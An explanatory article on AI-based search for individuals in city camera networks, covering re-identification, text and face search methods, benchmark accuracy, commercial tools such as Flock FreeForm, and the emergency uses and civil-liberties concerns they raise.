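# AI Search for Individuals in City Camera and Sensor Data: Emergency Uses and Civil-Liberties Risks

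## What a city-wide search for a person is

Person search means finding where and when a particular person appears in live or recorded video from many cameras. In October 2025 an 88-year-old man with dementia left his home in Anyang, a city just south of Seoul. Police had only one blurry picture of him, taken from behind by a lift camera, which showed a white hat and a cane. Software compared it with footage from more than 2,000 cameras in about a second, and officers found him alive three hours after the search began, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Gets the Job Done*.

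### The parts of a search

The query is whatever the searcher supplies, in this case the picture of the man's back. The software compares it with a set of stored images called the gallery. In a city-wide search, the gallery can include images of every pedestrian the cameras recorded over several hours or days.

Comparing two photographs directly works badly, because the same person looks different from another angle or in another light. A model therefore converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, often several hundred of them. Its developers train it until two pictures of one person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The software can then score any pair. A common score treats the lists as vectors *q* and *g* and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

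similarity(*q*, *g*) = (*q* · *g*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*g*‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and it drops towards zero or below as they diverge.

An operator can either review the highest-scoring images, such as the top twenty, or set a threshold, the similarity score above which the system reports a match. A false match is a result above the threshold that shows a different person. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. Even a low rate can produce several false matches in a city-wide search. At one in 100,000, a gallery with a million images of other people yields about ten per query. Raising the threshold removes some false matches but also some true sightings, and when the person sought is confused and out in the cold, missing a sighting may be the worse mistake.

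One of the three kinds of query is a face photo. The software compares faces, so a camera must have caught the person's face at a usable size and angle. Police more often run this comparison in the other direction. CJTTEC's *Real-Time Crime Centers* describes software that compares an unknown face from a camera with a database of known people, such as jail photographs. CJTTEC is a technology-testing centre funded by the US Justice Department. In a missing-person case, the family supplies the known face and the software looks for it in the city's footage.

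A full-body image allows re-identification, which means recognising the same person in another camera's images from the whole body and clothing, without needing the face. This made the Anyang picture usable. But the search depends heavily on what the person is wearing, so a man who takes off his hat and coat becomes harder to find.

Often searchers have no picture of the person, only a description. Text-based person search ranks images of people by how well they fit a written description. Developers can train a model to give a sentence and a matching image similar embeddings, so the score above applies unchanged. In June 2025 operators in Anyang entered "gray T-shirt and black cropped pants" to look for a man whose family feared for his life (Asia Business Daily, *Entered "gray T-shirt and black cropped pants"... AI Locates Missing Person*). In *ARGOS*, a test for search software that questions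 a witness, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) point out that the method assumes one description is enough to single a person out, while real witnesses remember partially, vaguely and a bit at a time.

### Live and retrospective search

Retrospective search goes through footage that cameras have already recorded. Police can choose whom to search for after the event, and they can look back as far as the city keeps its video. For live search, police draw up a watchlist of wanted or missing people in advance, and the software compares everyone who passes a camera with that list.

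In an emergency, a retrospective search gives a person's route and last sighting, which may be hours old. A live search can give their current location, but only if they are already on the list and walk past a camera. A search for a wandering patient may need both, first to learn which way the patient went and then to detect them when they next pass a camera.

### The cameras, the records and the room that joins them

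A city-wide search for a person does not require a purpose-built network. Cities already own traffic cameras and street cameras that operators can turn and zoom, and police forces have body-worn and dashboard cameras. Drones also stream video, and CJTTEC lists searches for missing people among their uses.

Private cameras widen the coverage considerably, and owners can enrol them in two ways. In Washington, DC, residents can register a doorbell camera, which tells police only that footage may exist there. Businesses can integrate their cameras, which lets police watch the feed live. In Atlanta, police reported 3,166 registered and 5,798 integrated cameras in June 2022. A year later the figures were 16,226 and 15,329, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group. The news site Context followed a police officer in Rialto, California, who had spent a year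 persuading owners to enrol. Owners agree to share their cameras, but the people who walk past them have not agreed to this.

Other inputs locate people indirectly, through their cars or phones. Plate readers photograph passing cars and log the plate, place and time, so police can trace a vehicle and infer who is in it. Common Dreams reported in 2026 that cameras from Flock Safety, the largest US supplier, perform more than 20 billion scans a month for over 5,000 agencies. Emergency-call records supply the starting point for a search. Some police forces can listen to a 911 call as it comes in, see the location of the caller's phone and follow it as it moves.

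Police combine these sources in real-time crime centres, control rooms whose software joins camera feeds, plate readers, emergency calls and other data. New York opened the first in 2005. CJTTEC gives two counts for the United States, more than 150 agencies according to EFF and more than 300 according to the centres' professional association. Despite the name, many police forces also use the centres to mine old data, as EFF's Atlas of Surveillance notes.

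A case from Arizona shows how combining sources can help a search. In February 2024 a man stabbed two women in and near Phoenix and fled in a stolen car. Plate readers detected the car as it entered Scottsdale, and staff in that city's real-time crime centre turned traffic cameras to find it. Once it stopped in a mall car park, they used the mall's cameras and a drone to guide officers to the man. Scottsdale's deputy chief described the case at a 2026 meeting of the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), an organisation of police leaders, which published the account in *Real-time crime centers are transforming policing* (2026). In that account, the search relied mainly on the car's plate, and no step involved a face or a description of clothing.

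The best-known software for these centres in the United States is Fusus, which Axon, the maker of Tasers and police body cameras, bought in 2024. Fusus puts city cameras, opted-in private cameras, body cameras, gunshot detectors and 911 dispatch on one map. 404 Media, a technology news site, found that it can also turn ordinary cameras into plate readers. The site's *Is Your Local Police Department Using Fusus AI-Enabled Cameras?* used scraped data to count more than a hundred police forces and cities with the system and nearly 200,000 connected cameras belonging to residents and businesses. By October 2026 the number of agencies had more than doubled to over 250, according to NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026), which relied on Axon's own figure. Because the first count was incomplete and the second came from a sales page, the true growth may be somewhat smaller, but the number has almost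 certainly risen.

Joining a city's separate systems does not always make the work faster. In Modesto, California, the integration software added six seconds each time staff moved a camera, and analysts who knew the city found it quicker to switch between systems by hand.

Evidence on what the centres achieve is limited and mostly concerns crime. A Miami study that CJTTEC summarises found that cases with the centre's help were 66% more likely to be solved than similar cases without it. However, the centre had helped with only 648 of 24,059 violent crimes, and cases with good video nearby may have been easier to solve from the start. Matching cases on recorded details cannot fully correct for this. Police officials at PERF's meeting conceded that they have many anecdotes and that rigorous evaluation is difficult.

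### From watching to indexing

The first large American systems collected camera feeds in one place for people to search. In the 2000s Chicago, under Mayor Richard M. Daley, linked more than 3,000 cameras to a central monitoring system through Operation Virtual Shield. The programme cost $217 million, much of it from federal homeland-security grants, and included sensors for biological, chemical and radiological hazards. Daley spoke of a camera on every street corner by 2016.

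New York's police built their system in stages. The 2005 crime centre began as a data warehouse, and a network of cameras and plate readers in Lower Manhattan followed from 2008. In August 2012 the police and Microsoft announced the Domain Awareness System, which was to cover all five boroughs. It grew to include some 18,000 connected cameras, at least two billion plate readings and 54 million emergency calls. The police keep the video for 30 days and the plate readings for at least five years. Officials presented the system as a defence against terrorism but acknowledged at the time that police could use its data for general law enforcement. That left room for function creep, in which a system justified for one purpose comes to be used for others.

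People could watch only a small part of the video such networks recorded. Two thousand cameras record 2,000 hours of video every hour, which would take one officer 83 days of nonstop viewing at normal speed, so officers had to guess which few cameras to check. Video analytics software removed that limit by labelling the people and vehicles in the footage, which turns video into what CJTTEC calls "a searchable data set". In its example, a thief escapes in a red truck, and staff filter the whole city's video for red trucks within the relevant hour and watch only those clips. New York's system also came to let officers search for people by details such as shirt colour.

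Software now does some of the live monitoring too. Axon Vision, which Axon (2026) announced, recognises activity in live camera feeds, so it can flag an incident before anyone has called or typed a query.

### Which emergencies

Missing people are the clearest case for a city-wide search. A child or a person with dementia may be unable to call for help, the danger grows by the hour, and the family can usually supply a photo or describe what the person was wearing. PERF's examples include an Atlanta officer who found a missing 74-year-old with dementia using an app that gives patrol officers access to the city's crime centre.

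During an attack, the search is for the attacker, based on descriptions from frightened witnesses. A false match can send armed officers towards a bystander. Other sensors may be more useful in the first minutes. Las Vegas police cut their response time to shootings from six minutes to two with gunshot detectors, which locate the sound but do not identify anyone.

Person search could also help in disasters and crowd accidents, but there is less evidence for these uses. Every success that PERF lists from its 2026 meeting concerned a crime or a missing person. Police1, a police trade site, mentions crime centres that help with street flooding and wildfires, but in both cases the cameras mainly show conditions on the ground. Person search would come afterwards, to find where a missing resident was last seen. In a dangerous crowd, the urgent task is measuring density, which doesn't require identifying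 anyone. Finding individuals becomes useful once people have been separated or hurt and relatives are looking for them.

### The dispute

To find one person in a city's video, software has to process everyone else in it too, as it did to find the man in Anyang. A live system can quickly discard data on people who don't match its watchlist, but a retrospective system has to keep it because nobody knows in advance who will be searched for next.

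Critics object to police always having this capability, whatever the merits of a particular search. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice told NPR that police once faced "organic friction" because following someone took officers, time and money, so they did it sparingly. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, compares the crime centres to a time machine and asks what a government would do with them if it wanted to silence a group or one person.

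Police answer that the lives saved and crimes solved outweigh the potential for misuse, and that the software only speeds up work they would do anyway. Michelle Iezzi, a deputy director in Maryland's Montgomery County police, told NPR, "if you're not up to no good, we're not looking at you."

Iezzi is talking about whom officers look at, and the critics about whom the software records, so both can be right. But the reply is a poor fit for the most sympathetic use of person search. No one suspected the man in Anyang of wrongdoing, but the police looked for him, as his family wanted. The same query would have found him just as quickly if he had been hiding from his family or on his way to a protest. These cases differ in who may run a search, for what reason, and with what check on the result.

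## Turning video into an index that can be searched by description

Before software can search video for "gray T-shirt and black cropped pants", it has to find the people in the footage and compute an embedding for each of them, which is a list of numbers. Nearly all the computing happens at this stage, before there is any query. The search that follows is a quick comparison of embeddings.

### From frames to stored embeddings

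First, a detection model scans a frame and draws a box around each person it finds, with a confidence score. It tends to miss people who are far away, in deep shadow or half hidden behind a parked van. Later steps cannot recover them, because only people with boxes enter the index.

A camera that records 25 frames a second yields 500 boxes for a person who stays in view for 20 seconds. Tracking software links these boxes into one short track. It predicts where each person's next box should be from their recent movement, picks the new box that overlaps the prediction most, and compares appearance when two boxes fit about equally well. When two people cross in a crowd, the tracker may swap them, so that half of a track shows one person and half shows the other. It may also lose someone behind a pillar and start a new track when they reappear, but this matters less because a search can still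 find both tracks.

The software then takes one or more clear images from the track, scales them to a fixed size and passes them to the embedding model. *Chat-Driven Text Generation and Interaction for Person Retrieval* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scaled every image to 384 by 128 pixels, a tall, narrow shape that suits a standing person. Enlarging a pedestrian who was only 60 pixels high adds no detail, so the embedding of a distant figure holds little beyond the rough colours of the clothes.

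Last, the software stores the embedding with the camera's location, the time and a pointer to the clip. An embedding of 512 four-byte numbers takes about two kilobytes, so a million tracks fill about two gigabytes. To answer a query, the software embeds it, skips entries outside the chosen hours and streets, then scores and sorts the rest. A single graphics card can score a million entries in well under a second.

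Older video analytics tagged people and vehicles from a fixed list of attributes, so an operator could search only for what was on the list. The entries in an index of embeddings contain no names, and no labels such as "red" or "hat", but an operator can search them using descriptions that nobody thought of when the city bought the system.

### How a model learns to match words with pictures

Re-identification compares images with images, so one model is enough. A written query needs a second model for text. Developers train the two models together on pairs of images and descriptions so that software can directly compare the embeddings they produce. *STaG* (Ji, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for adapting person search to new cameras, describes the usual procedure.

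Each training step takes a batch of *M* images with their *M* descriptions. The models compute an embedding for every image and every description, and scale each one to length 1. Call the results *v*₁ … *v*ₘ for the images and *t*₁ … *t*ₘ for the texts. Because all lengths are now 1, the bottom of the cosine formula disappears and the similarity is a plain sum of products:

similarity(*v*ᵢ, *t*ⱼ) = *v*ᵢ · *t*ⱼ

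Training then adjusts both models to reduce a contrastive loss, a number that is small when each image scores higher with its own description than with the other descriptions in the batch:

L(image→text) = −(1/*M*) Σᵢ log [ exp(*v*ᵢ · *t*ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*v*ᵢ · *t*ⱼ / τ) ]

The fraction in square brackets lies between 0 and 1, and one can read it as the probability the model gives to the right description. A second loss, L(text→image), does the same in the other direction, asking which image belongs to each description. The total is the average of the two:

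L = ½ [ L(image→text) + L(text→image) ]

The temperature τ controls how much small differences in score count. Suppose a batch has only two descriptions, and an image scores 0.30 with the right one and 0.20 with the wrong one. At τ = 1 the fraction is 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. At τ = 0.05 the same scores give 0.88. A low temperature also makes the closest wrong answers dominate the loss, so training concentrates on hard cases, such as distinguishing two men in dark jackets when only one carries a bag.

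Photographs of pedestrians are plentiful, but describing each one by hand is slow and expensive, so several groups now use models to write the descriptions. *Generative Retrieval for Unsupervised Text-Based Person Search* (Ye, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to ask and answer questions about each image's clothing, colours and accessories, compare the image with a similar one to bring out the differences, and reword the result in several styles. This produced 3.6 million image-description pairs from 1.2 million images, with descriptions averaging 61 words. Some of the descriptions are wrong, so the training gives less weight to pairs that seem mismatched. *Vision-Grounded Semantic Learning and Alignment for Scalable Multilingual Text-Based Person Retrieval* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) filters existing English pairs down to 2.5 million and uses language models to translate the descriptions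 into Chinese, French and German, for 10 million pairs in all.

### How researchers score the search

Each test query describes a person who appears in a gallery of images. Rank-1 is the share of queries for which the top result shows the right person. Rank-10 is the share for which the right person appears in the top ten, which is closer to how an operator works through a page of results.

Neither number shows whether the search found every image of the person, so researchers use mean average precision (mAP) for that. Suppose the gallery holds three images of the woman described, and the software ranks them first, fourth and tenth. At the first result, one out of one is correct, at the fourth, two out of four, and at the tenth, three out of ten. The average of 1, 0.5 and 0.3 gives this query an average precision of 0.6, whereas Rank-1 would count the search as a complete success. mAP is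 the mean of the average precision over all queries.

The table gives recent high scores on three standard datasets. The RSTPReid figures come from *Towards Robust Text-to-Image Person Retrieval* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

| Dataset | People in test | Images in test | Rank-1 (%) | mAP (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUHK-PEDES | 1,000 | 3,074 | 79.4 | 71.5 | Zhou and colleagues |
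| ICFG-PEDES | 1,000 | 19,848 | 70.5 | 44.7 | Zhou and colleagues |
| RSTPReid | 200 | 1,000 | 73.8 | 55.7 | Yuan and colleagues |

On CUHK-PEDES, the right person was in the top ten results 95.5% of the time. Progress on that dataset has been steady but not fast. IRRA, a widely used model from 2023, ranked the right person first 73.4% of the time. Searching in Chinese, French or German instead of English lowers the new model's score by only about two points.

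ICFG-PEDES has about twenty test images of each person, compared with three in CUHK-PEDES, and search models score far lower on it in mAP than in Rank-1. The first result is usually right, but many of the person's other images appear far down the list. That is acceptable for a police team that wants one lead, but a team trying to reconstruct a missing patient's route will have gaps in it.

These tests are easier than a real search in at least three ways. The galleries hold at most 20,000 images, while a city has millions. The person is always in the gallery, whereas a missing man may never have passed a camera, and the software will still return its twenty best guesses. The descriptions come from people who were looking at the picture, whereas a witness works from memory. Ji and colleagues make the same objection to other researchers' training data, since someone must already have inspected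 an image to describe the particular pedestrian in it. Zhou and colleagues' model reached 91.7% on UFineBench, a test with unusually detailed descriptions, so the amount of detail probably matters a good deal, though the images differ too.

### A new place, other words, other clothes

Researchers usually train and test a model on images from the same dataset. A police force that buys a system uses it on footage from its own cameras, with different streets, weather and local dress. Benchmarks come closest to these conditions when researchers train a model on one dataset and test it on another.

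Scores drop sharply when a model is tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. IRRA's score on CUHK-PEDES fell from 73.4% to 33.4% when Ji and colleagues trained it on ICFG-PEDES instead, and the score of a stronger model, RaSa, fell from 76.5% to 48.7%. The loss may be larger in practice, because Ji and colleagues also gave both models machine-written descriptions of CUHK-PEDES images, and an off-the-shelf product would not have such descriptions for a new dataset.

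The paper's own method recovers part of the loss. It has a model describe unlabelled images from the new cameras. Machine descriptions have their own style, so the method also trains on images that have both a human and a machine description, which teaches the text model to ignore differences in phrasing. It also adjusts each new image's embedding using similar images from both datasets. The method raised RaSa's score to 57.4%, still 19 points below its score when trained and tested on the same dataset. A city could adapt a system this way without paying anyone to write descriptions, but it would be using footage of its own residents as training data.

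The wording of the query also matters. Yuan and colleagues give the example of "a man wearing a blue jacket" and "a man with a blue jacket", which mean the same thing but have different embeddings, and some rewordings shift the emphasis from the trousers to the coat. The researchers call this expression drift. To reduce it, they have a language model rewrite the query thirty times, then add 0.75 times the average embedding of the rewrites to the original embedding. They treat the gallery similarly, adding text descriptions of each image, and neither step requires retraining.

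The gains are modest. Rank-1 accuracy for IRRA on RSTPReid rose from 60.2% to 63.1%, and the best model tested gained about half a percentage point on CUHK-PEDES. Drift may reduce accuracy only slightly on average, or averaging rewrites may do little to correct it. The effect on a single search can still be large, so an operator who gets nothing useful from a query can try rewording it.

The biggest problem with searching by clothing is that people change clothes. *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit, 2026) reports that when a person's clothing stays the same, benchmark results for re-identification from full-body images are close to saturated. After a change of clothes, the model has to rely on face, body shape or gait, and results become erratic. SapiensID, a leading model, has an mAP of 72.6% on one clothes-changing benchmark and 17.8% on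 another. A rival model, DIFFER, scores 64.7% and 31.6% on the same two benchmarks. A buyer who saw only one of these tests would badly misjudge either model.

Relying on clothing is less of a problem in an emergency, because someone who walked out of a care home two hours ago is most likely wearing the same clothes, perhaps minus a coat. It is a bigger problem in a search across weeks or months, which investigators would want when tracing a suspect's habits. So the method works best over short periods, when it is also easiest to justify.

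### Checking the top results with a second model

Ranking by embedding is fast because the software computes each image's embedding once and reuses it for every query. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images and text, can compare two pictures much more carefully, but it has to process the images again for each query. At one second per image, it would take about eleven and a half days to search a million images. Recent systems therefore use embeddings to produce a short list and a vision-language model to reorder it.

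Dominguez-Dager and colleagues tested this on the clothes-changing problem. SapiensID and DIFFER each rank the gallery, and if their top results show the same person, the system accepts that answer. If they disagree, as they did on 60% of queries, the system merges each model's top eight into a pool of up to sixteen images and uses Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available vision-language model, to rank them. Such models sometimes attribute details from one image to another, so the researchers wrote a label into each image.

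The test footage, a benchmark called CHIRLA, was recorded over seven months by seven cameras in an office. Average Rank-1 rose from 51.4% for the better single model to 64.4% with the judge. Combining the two models' scores without the judge gave only 55.0%. In the hardest condition, where days separated the images, Rank-1 rose from 35.5% to 46.9%, so the top result was still wrong more than half the time, even though the footage shows only 22 people.

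The judge can only reorder the candidates it receives, and in 9% of the disputed queries the right person was not among them. This exact design would also be hard to use on a city's video, because checking whether the two models agree requires identifying which gallery images show the same person. The test gallery had identity labels for this, but pedestrians in street footage are unlabeled, so a city would have to run the judge on every query or find another sign of agreement.

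Xie and colleagues use a vision-language model on written queries, mainly to deal with vague ones. It goes down the top twenty results until it finds an image that it judges to fit the description, which they call the anchor. The system then asks the model about details the description left out, such as shoes or a bag, and the model answers by looking at the anchor. It adds the answers to the query and ranks the gallery again with a weighted average of the old and new scores:

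new score = λ · S(original query) + (1 − λ) · S(expanded query)

The anchor itself gets the maximum score. With this method and machine-written training descriptions, a model that had seen no human-written descriptions reached 67.8% on CUHK-PEDES. The same retrieval model reaches 75.9% when trained on human-written descriptions.

In a police search, though, the expansion carries a risk that the benchmark score doesn't reflect, because the added details come from a candidate's picture rather than from the witness. If the anchor is the wrong man, the system adds his shoes and bag to the query and searches for more images of him. The operator then sees a page of results that all fit a description the witness never gave. *ARGOS*, the test by Kim and colleagues, directs its questions to the witness, which is slower but brings in new information.

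### Searching for what a person is doing

In an emergency, the useful description may be "an old man lying on the pavement". Ordinary person search handles such queries badly because its developers train it to ignore posture, so that the same person gets the same embedding whether walking, sitting or bending down.

*LightAIR* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a variant in which the software must tell "a man in red standing" from "a man in red falling". Earlier systems first estimated the positions of the person's joints. This fails when something blocks the view, the image is low-resolution or the body is in an extreme position, and a fall often involves all three.

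LightAIR avoids estimating joints. It collects action words from the training descriptions and computes an embedding for each. It then expresses the action in an image as a mixture of a few of these, giving a vector *z*. To get the appearance on its own, it removes from the image's embedding *v* everything that points in the direction of *z*:

appearance = (I − Π) *v*,  where Π = *z z*ᵀ / ‖*z*‖²

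Here I is the identity matrix and Π picks out the part of *v* that lies along *z*. During training, when two pictures show the same clothes but different actions, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to link the action to the clothes, so that "red shirt" starts to mean "falling". LightAIR also removes the part of each training update that would create this link. Zhang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on PAB, the main benchmark for the task.

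The method works on single images, which limits what it can recognise. One frame can show a fall but not wandering, because a confused person walking in circles looks like anyone else on the street in any single frame. Detecting wandering requires the whole track, or several tracks.

### Why the index comes before the emergency

Seoul's city government says its system analyses 100 hours of footage in 10 minutes, 600 times faster than watching it. At that speed, a single unit would need 123,000 ÷ 600 = 205 hours, or about eight and a half days, to analyse one hour of video from each of the city's 123,000 cameras.

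A city can get round this in three ways. It can buy more machines, but finishing that hour of video within ten minutes would take 1,230 units. It can search a smaller area. Or it can analyse the video as it arrives and keep the embeddings, so that each later search takes seconds; 205 units running all the time would be enough for this. At Seoul's stated speed, analysing one hour of video from Anyang's 2,000 cameras would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. The search in Anyang took about a second, so the system had almost certainly done most of the work in advance.

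The second option deserves more attention than it gets. If a family notices within half an hour that a patient has left, and knows from where, perhaps 100 cameras matter, and one unit can process an hour of video from all of them in ten minutes. People elsewhere in the city don't need to be in an index. This stops working when the report comes late. After three hours, someone walking at three kilometres an hour could be up to nine kilometres away, and a circle of that radius covers about two-fifths the area of Seoul. The single unit would take more than ten days to process three hours of video from all the cameras in that circle. Late reports are common with people who live alone, so a city that wants to help them has a reason to prefer the always-on index.

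The drawback is that the index has an entry, with a time and a place, for everyone who passes a camera, even before anyone is being searched for. The ACLU of Maine, a state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, compares AI cameras of this kind to an army of police officers on every block, noting what passers-by do and wear, down to the words on a T-shirt. Embeddings contain no written notes, so the comparison is a little inexact, but the effect is similar because the software can produce the equivalent of a note whenever someone asks. The entries are also so small that a city could keep them long after deleting the video, and a rule that limits only how long police keep footage would not cover them.

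### Flock's FreeForm

The best-documented commercial tool of this kind in the United States is FreeForm, made by the plate-reader company Flock Safety. Users type a description in ordinary language. Flock Safety's product page, *Flock FreeForm*, gives the examples "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" and "dark SUV with rear bumper damage". Vehicle results can come from plate readers or video, but results for people come only from video, so a town with only Flock's plate readers cannot use FreeForm to search for pedestrians. FreeForm accepts video from Flock's own camera, Condor, which can zoom in on people automatically, and from other manufacturers' cameras. A search can also include the cameras of other police forces, campuses and businesses if their owners have agreed to share.

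Officers' search terms became public in July 2026, when 404 Media reviewed search data for *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*. It found at least hundreds of searches for people, including "heavy-set male with a black and white hat" and "person on skateboard". Some covered many hundreds of cameras at once, and some named the target's race or signs of their political affiliation. *Surprise, Surprise*, an article about the findings on the car-news site Jalopnik, quotes more searches, including "male with tattoos" and one that begins "white woman wearing grey shirt, blonde hair".

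Many of these descriptions would fit dozens of people in any large town. A search for "male with tattoos" can hardly single out a particular person unless the officer limits it to one street and a few minutes and then looks through the results. Other descriptions are specific enough to match only one person. Flock Safety says that FreeForm works without facial recognition and is not meant to identify particular people. This is accurate in the sense that the tool returns images without names, but an officer who already knows whom she is looking for and what that person is wearing that day can use it to find out where they went.

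In September 2026 the magazine WIRED reconstructed part of the interface from code that Flock's site sends to officers' browsers. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* reports that the interface includes an "AI-powered watch list" as well as one-off searches. An officer marks part of a city and enters a description, and the system monitors the video cameras there until someone matches the description. Flock's page advertises the same function as alerts for when "your suspect appears".

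For a standing alert, the software stores the query's embedding, compares each new passer-by with it, and notifies the officer when the match passes a set threshold. Unlike an entry on a face watchlist, the query describes a type of person. TechRadar's example, "person wearing scrubs", would trigger alerts near a hospital at every change of shift.

Flock's tool blocks certain search terms. TechRadar lists race, ethnicity and religion among the blocked subjects but doesn't mention politics. The interface warns that AI can make mistakes. Before the software opens, officers must accept a statement that they are responsible for their searches and that the system records every query. That record matters because some officers have run searches they had no right to run. Officers can also rate the results, and the system uses the ratings to refine them.

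The block on race seems inconsistent with the searches that 404 Media found. Flock may have introduced it after those searches, or the filter may miss some phrasings. Either way, the filter checks the words of the query and does not change the index. The embeddings still reflect skin, hair and dress, which the software needs to find a lost child from a parent's description. A search for the clothes that members of a religion wear could therefore get through even if the filter blocks the religion's name.

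The warning about mistakes is even weaker. TechRadar notes that officers have no real way to judge how inaccurate the results might be. The benchmark scores above don't help them, because none of those tests includes Flock's model and all use cropped pictures of people known to be in the gallery. Flock's page quotes an operator in Elk Grove, California, who used to go through 6,000 hits and now gets three with one click. The operator was looking for a car, and the shorter list saves time only if it includes the right one.

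## Searching by face or gait

Face matching can find someone weeks after they disappeared, because a face changes more slowly than clothing, and it can help confirm who they are. But it needs a much better picture than a clothing search does, and street cameras often can't provide one.

### How face matching works

Face matching works like re-identification with an added alignment step. The software finds each face in an image and draws a box around it. To align the face, it locates landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, then rotates and scales the picture until they sit in standard positions. A model computes an embedding from the aligned face. Its developers train it on many photos of each person, taken in different years and in different light, so that hair, expression and shadow affect the embedding as little as possible. The software compares two embeddings and reports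 a match if their similarity score reaches the threshold.

Old face recognition software is bad at matching photos of a person taken years apart. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms from around the world. *Face Recognition*, a June 2026 talk by NIST scientist Patrick Grother, compares two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2014 gave them a similarity score that nearly half of all pairs of strangers would reach. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach. A police force still running ten-year-old software therefore has a far weaker tool than current test results suggest.

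### One comparison or millions

A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it makes a one-to-one check. It compares one face with one stored face, so a stranger has a single chance of a false match. Apple puts that chance at about one in a million for Face ID. A one-to-many search compares a face with everyone in a gallery or on a watchlist, and each comparison is another chance of error. If the false match rate is FMR and the list has *N* people, the chance that someone who isn't on the list matches at least one of them is

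false positive rate = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ ≈ *N* × FMR

The approximation holds while *N* × FMR is far below 1. Grother's example is a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. Each innocent visitor has a one in 2,000 chance of setting off an alert, so 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false alerts. Some algorithms adjust their scores so that the chance of a false alert stays roughly constant as the list grows.

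Even a search for one missing person can produce many false matches, because the system compares her face with every face the cameras record. If 10,000 cameras each recorded 5,000 faces a day, the system would make 50 million comparisons, and a false-match rate of one in a million would give police about 50 false alerts a day. If they searched only the 100 cameras nearest her home, they would get about one every two days.

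Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but increases misses, so NIST reports the two errors together. It fixes the false positive rate and measures the miss rate, the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to report them. Paravision's *NIST FRVT 1:N Face Recognition Performance Assessment* gives an example from 2020, when the company's algorithm was among the best at matching side views of faces to frontal photos. With the threshold set so that one search in 1,000 produced a false positive, the algorithm missed 39% of the people.

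Operators can also lower the threshold during a search. In Grother's example, software from Clearview AI, a company that sells face search to police, returns nothing at a threshold of 45 and two candidates at 42, scoring 43.1 and 42.8. The lower threshold gives investigators possible leads, but the scores do little to show which candidate is the better match.

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) divides searches into "identification", which uses a score threshold, and "investigation", which returns a fixed number of candidates however low they score. Retrospective searches can work either way, because an officer has time to review a list of candidates. Live searches need a threshold, since nobody can review a list for every passer-by. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* points out that without a threshold, the reviewer must reject every candidate if the right person isn't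 in the gallery.

### What the NIST tests show

NIST's one-to-many tests use galleries of up to 12 million people and several kinds of photo, including police mugshots, webcam pictures, side views and images from border crossings. In August 2026 the French company Idemia came first in every mugshot test, including the largest, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026). ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026) reports that Idemia's software made over 40% fewer errors in searches of visa photos than its 2025 entry. The leading software is therefore still improving quickly, even on controlled photos.

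Grother says a recent leading algorithm will find the person every time if their photo is in the database and isn't too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality is within what he calls the "capture envelope", but he lists exceptions, such as twins. The capture envelope is the range of head angle, light, resolution, blur and how much of the face is covered within which the software works.

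To show how much head rotation the software now tolerates, he put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people, then searched for it with other photos of himself, using ten algorithms. They ranked the portrait first, with a high score, even when the search photo showed him in full profile or with his head tipped up or down by 55 degrees. In a similar trial with software from about 2023, the most extreme side view that succeeded was 60 degrees. Some photos still cause problems. With one, the portrait did not appear in the top 50 results, and with another, only one algorithm found it, in 15th place. One man's photos can't provide an error rate, but compared with the 39% of side views missed in 2020, these results suggest that head angle alone is a much smaller obstacle than it used to be.

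### From clean photos to street video

Street video usually combines several problems for face search. A full-HD camera on a five-metre pole might cover a 20-metre width of street at a distance of 20 metres. At that distance, a pedestrian's face is about 14 pixels wide. At six metres it is about 40 pixels wide, but the camera looks down at 30 degrees, and a hat brim or bowed head may hide most of the face. Poor light also requires a longer exposure. In a thirtieth of a second, someone walking across the view moves nearly five centimetres, a third of the width of a face, which blurs the features.

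Faces that are tiny in the image cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows that software can give a high similarity score to a 32-by-24-pixel face and a normal picture of someone else. He advises keeping such images out of the system. Turning the head sideways also raises both kinds of error. So a threshold that gives one false match in a million on passport photos may give many more on a street. A city would have to measure the rate on its own footage.

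Face recognition software can still match a face that is partly covered. One of the photos of Grother that the software matched shows him in sunglasses. Masks hide more of the face, and Apple warns that false matches are more likely when people use Face ID with a mask on.

Video gives face recognition software more chances than a single photo, and the software needs only one frame of a person's track in which the face is sharp and turned towards the lens. Live systems therefore work best with cameras that people walk towards, such as one at the top of an escalator. A wide shot of a square is more useful for a search by clothing.

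### Why missing people are hard queries

In a missing-person search, the query is usually a good photo from the family, and the gallery holds poorer images from cameras. The family's photo can also cause problems, because the best portrait of an elderly relative may be 10 or 15 years old. In NIST tests that matched people with photos taken 10 to 15 years earlier, accuracy was highest for those aged 30 to 60 in the older photo, and most people with dementia are older than that.

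Teenagers are harder still to recognize, because their faces change fast. Grother reports results for a 2024 Clearview algorithm that searched a gallery of 1.6 million people, all photographed on arrival at airports. Ten years after a photo taken in early adolescence, the software missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. These were decent front-facing photos, so the miss rate on street video would be higher. Aging affects searches for children who vanished years ago. A child who went missing this afternoon will look just like a recent photo, but Apple warns that false matches are more common among children under 13, whose distinct features may not have developed yet.

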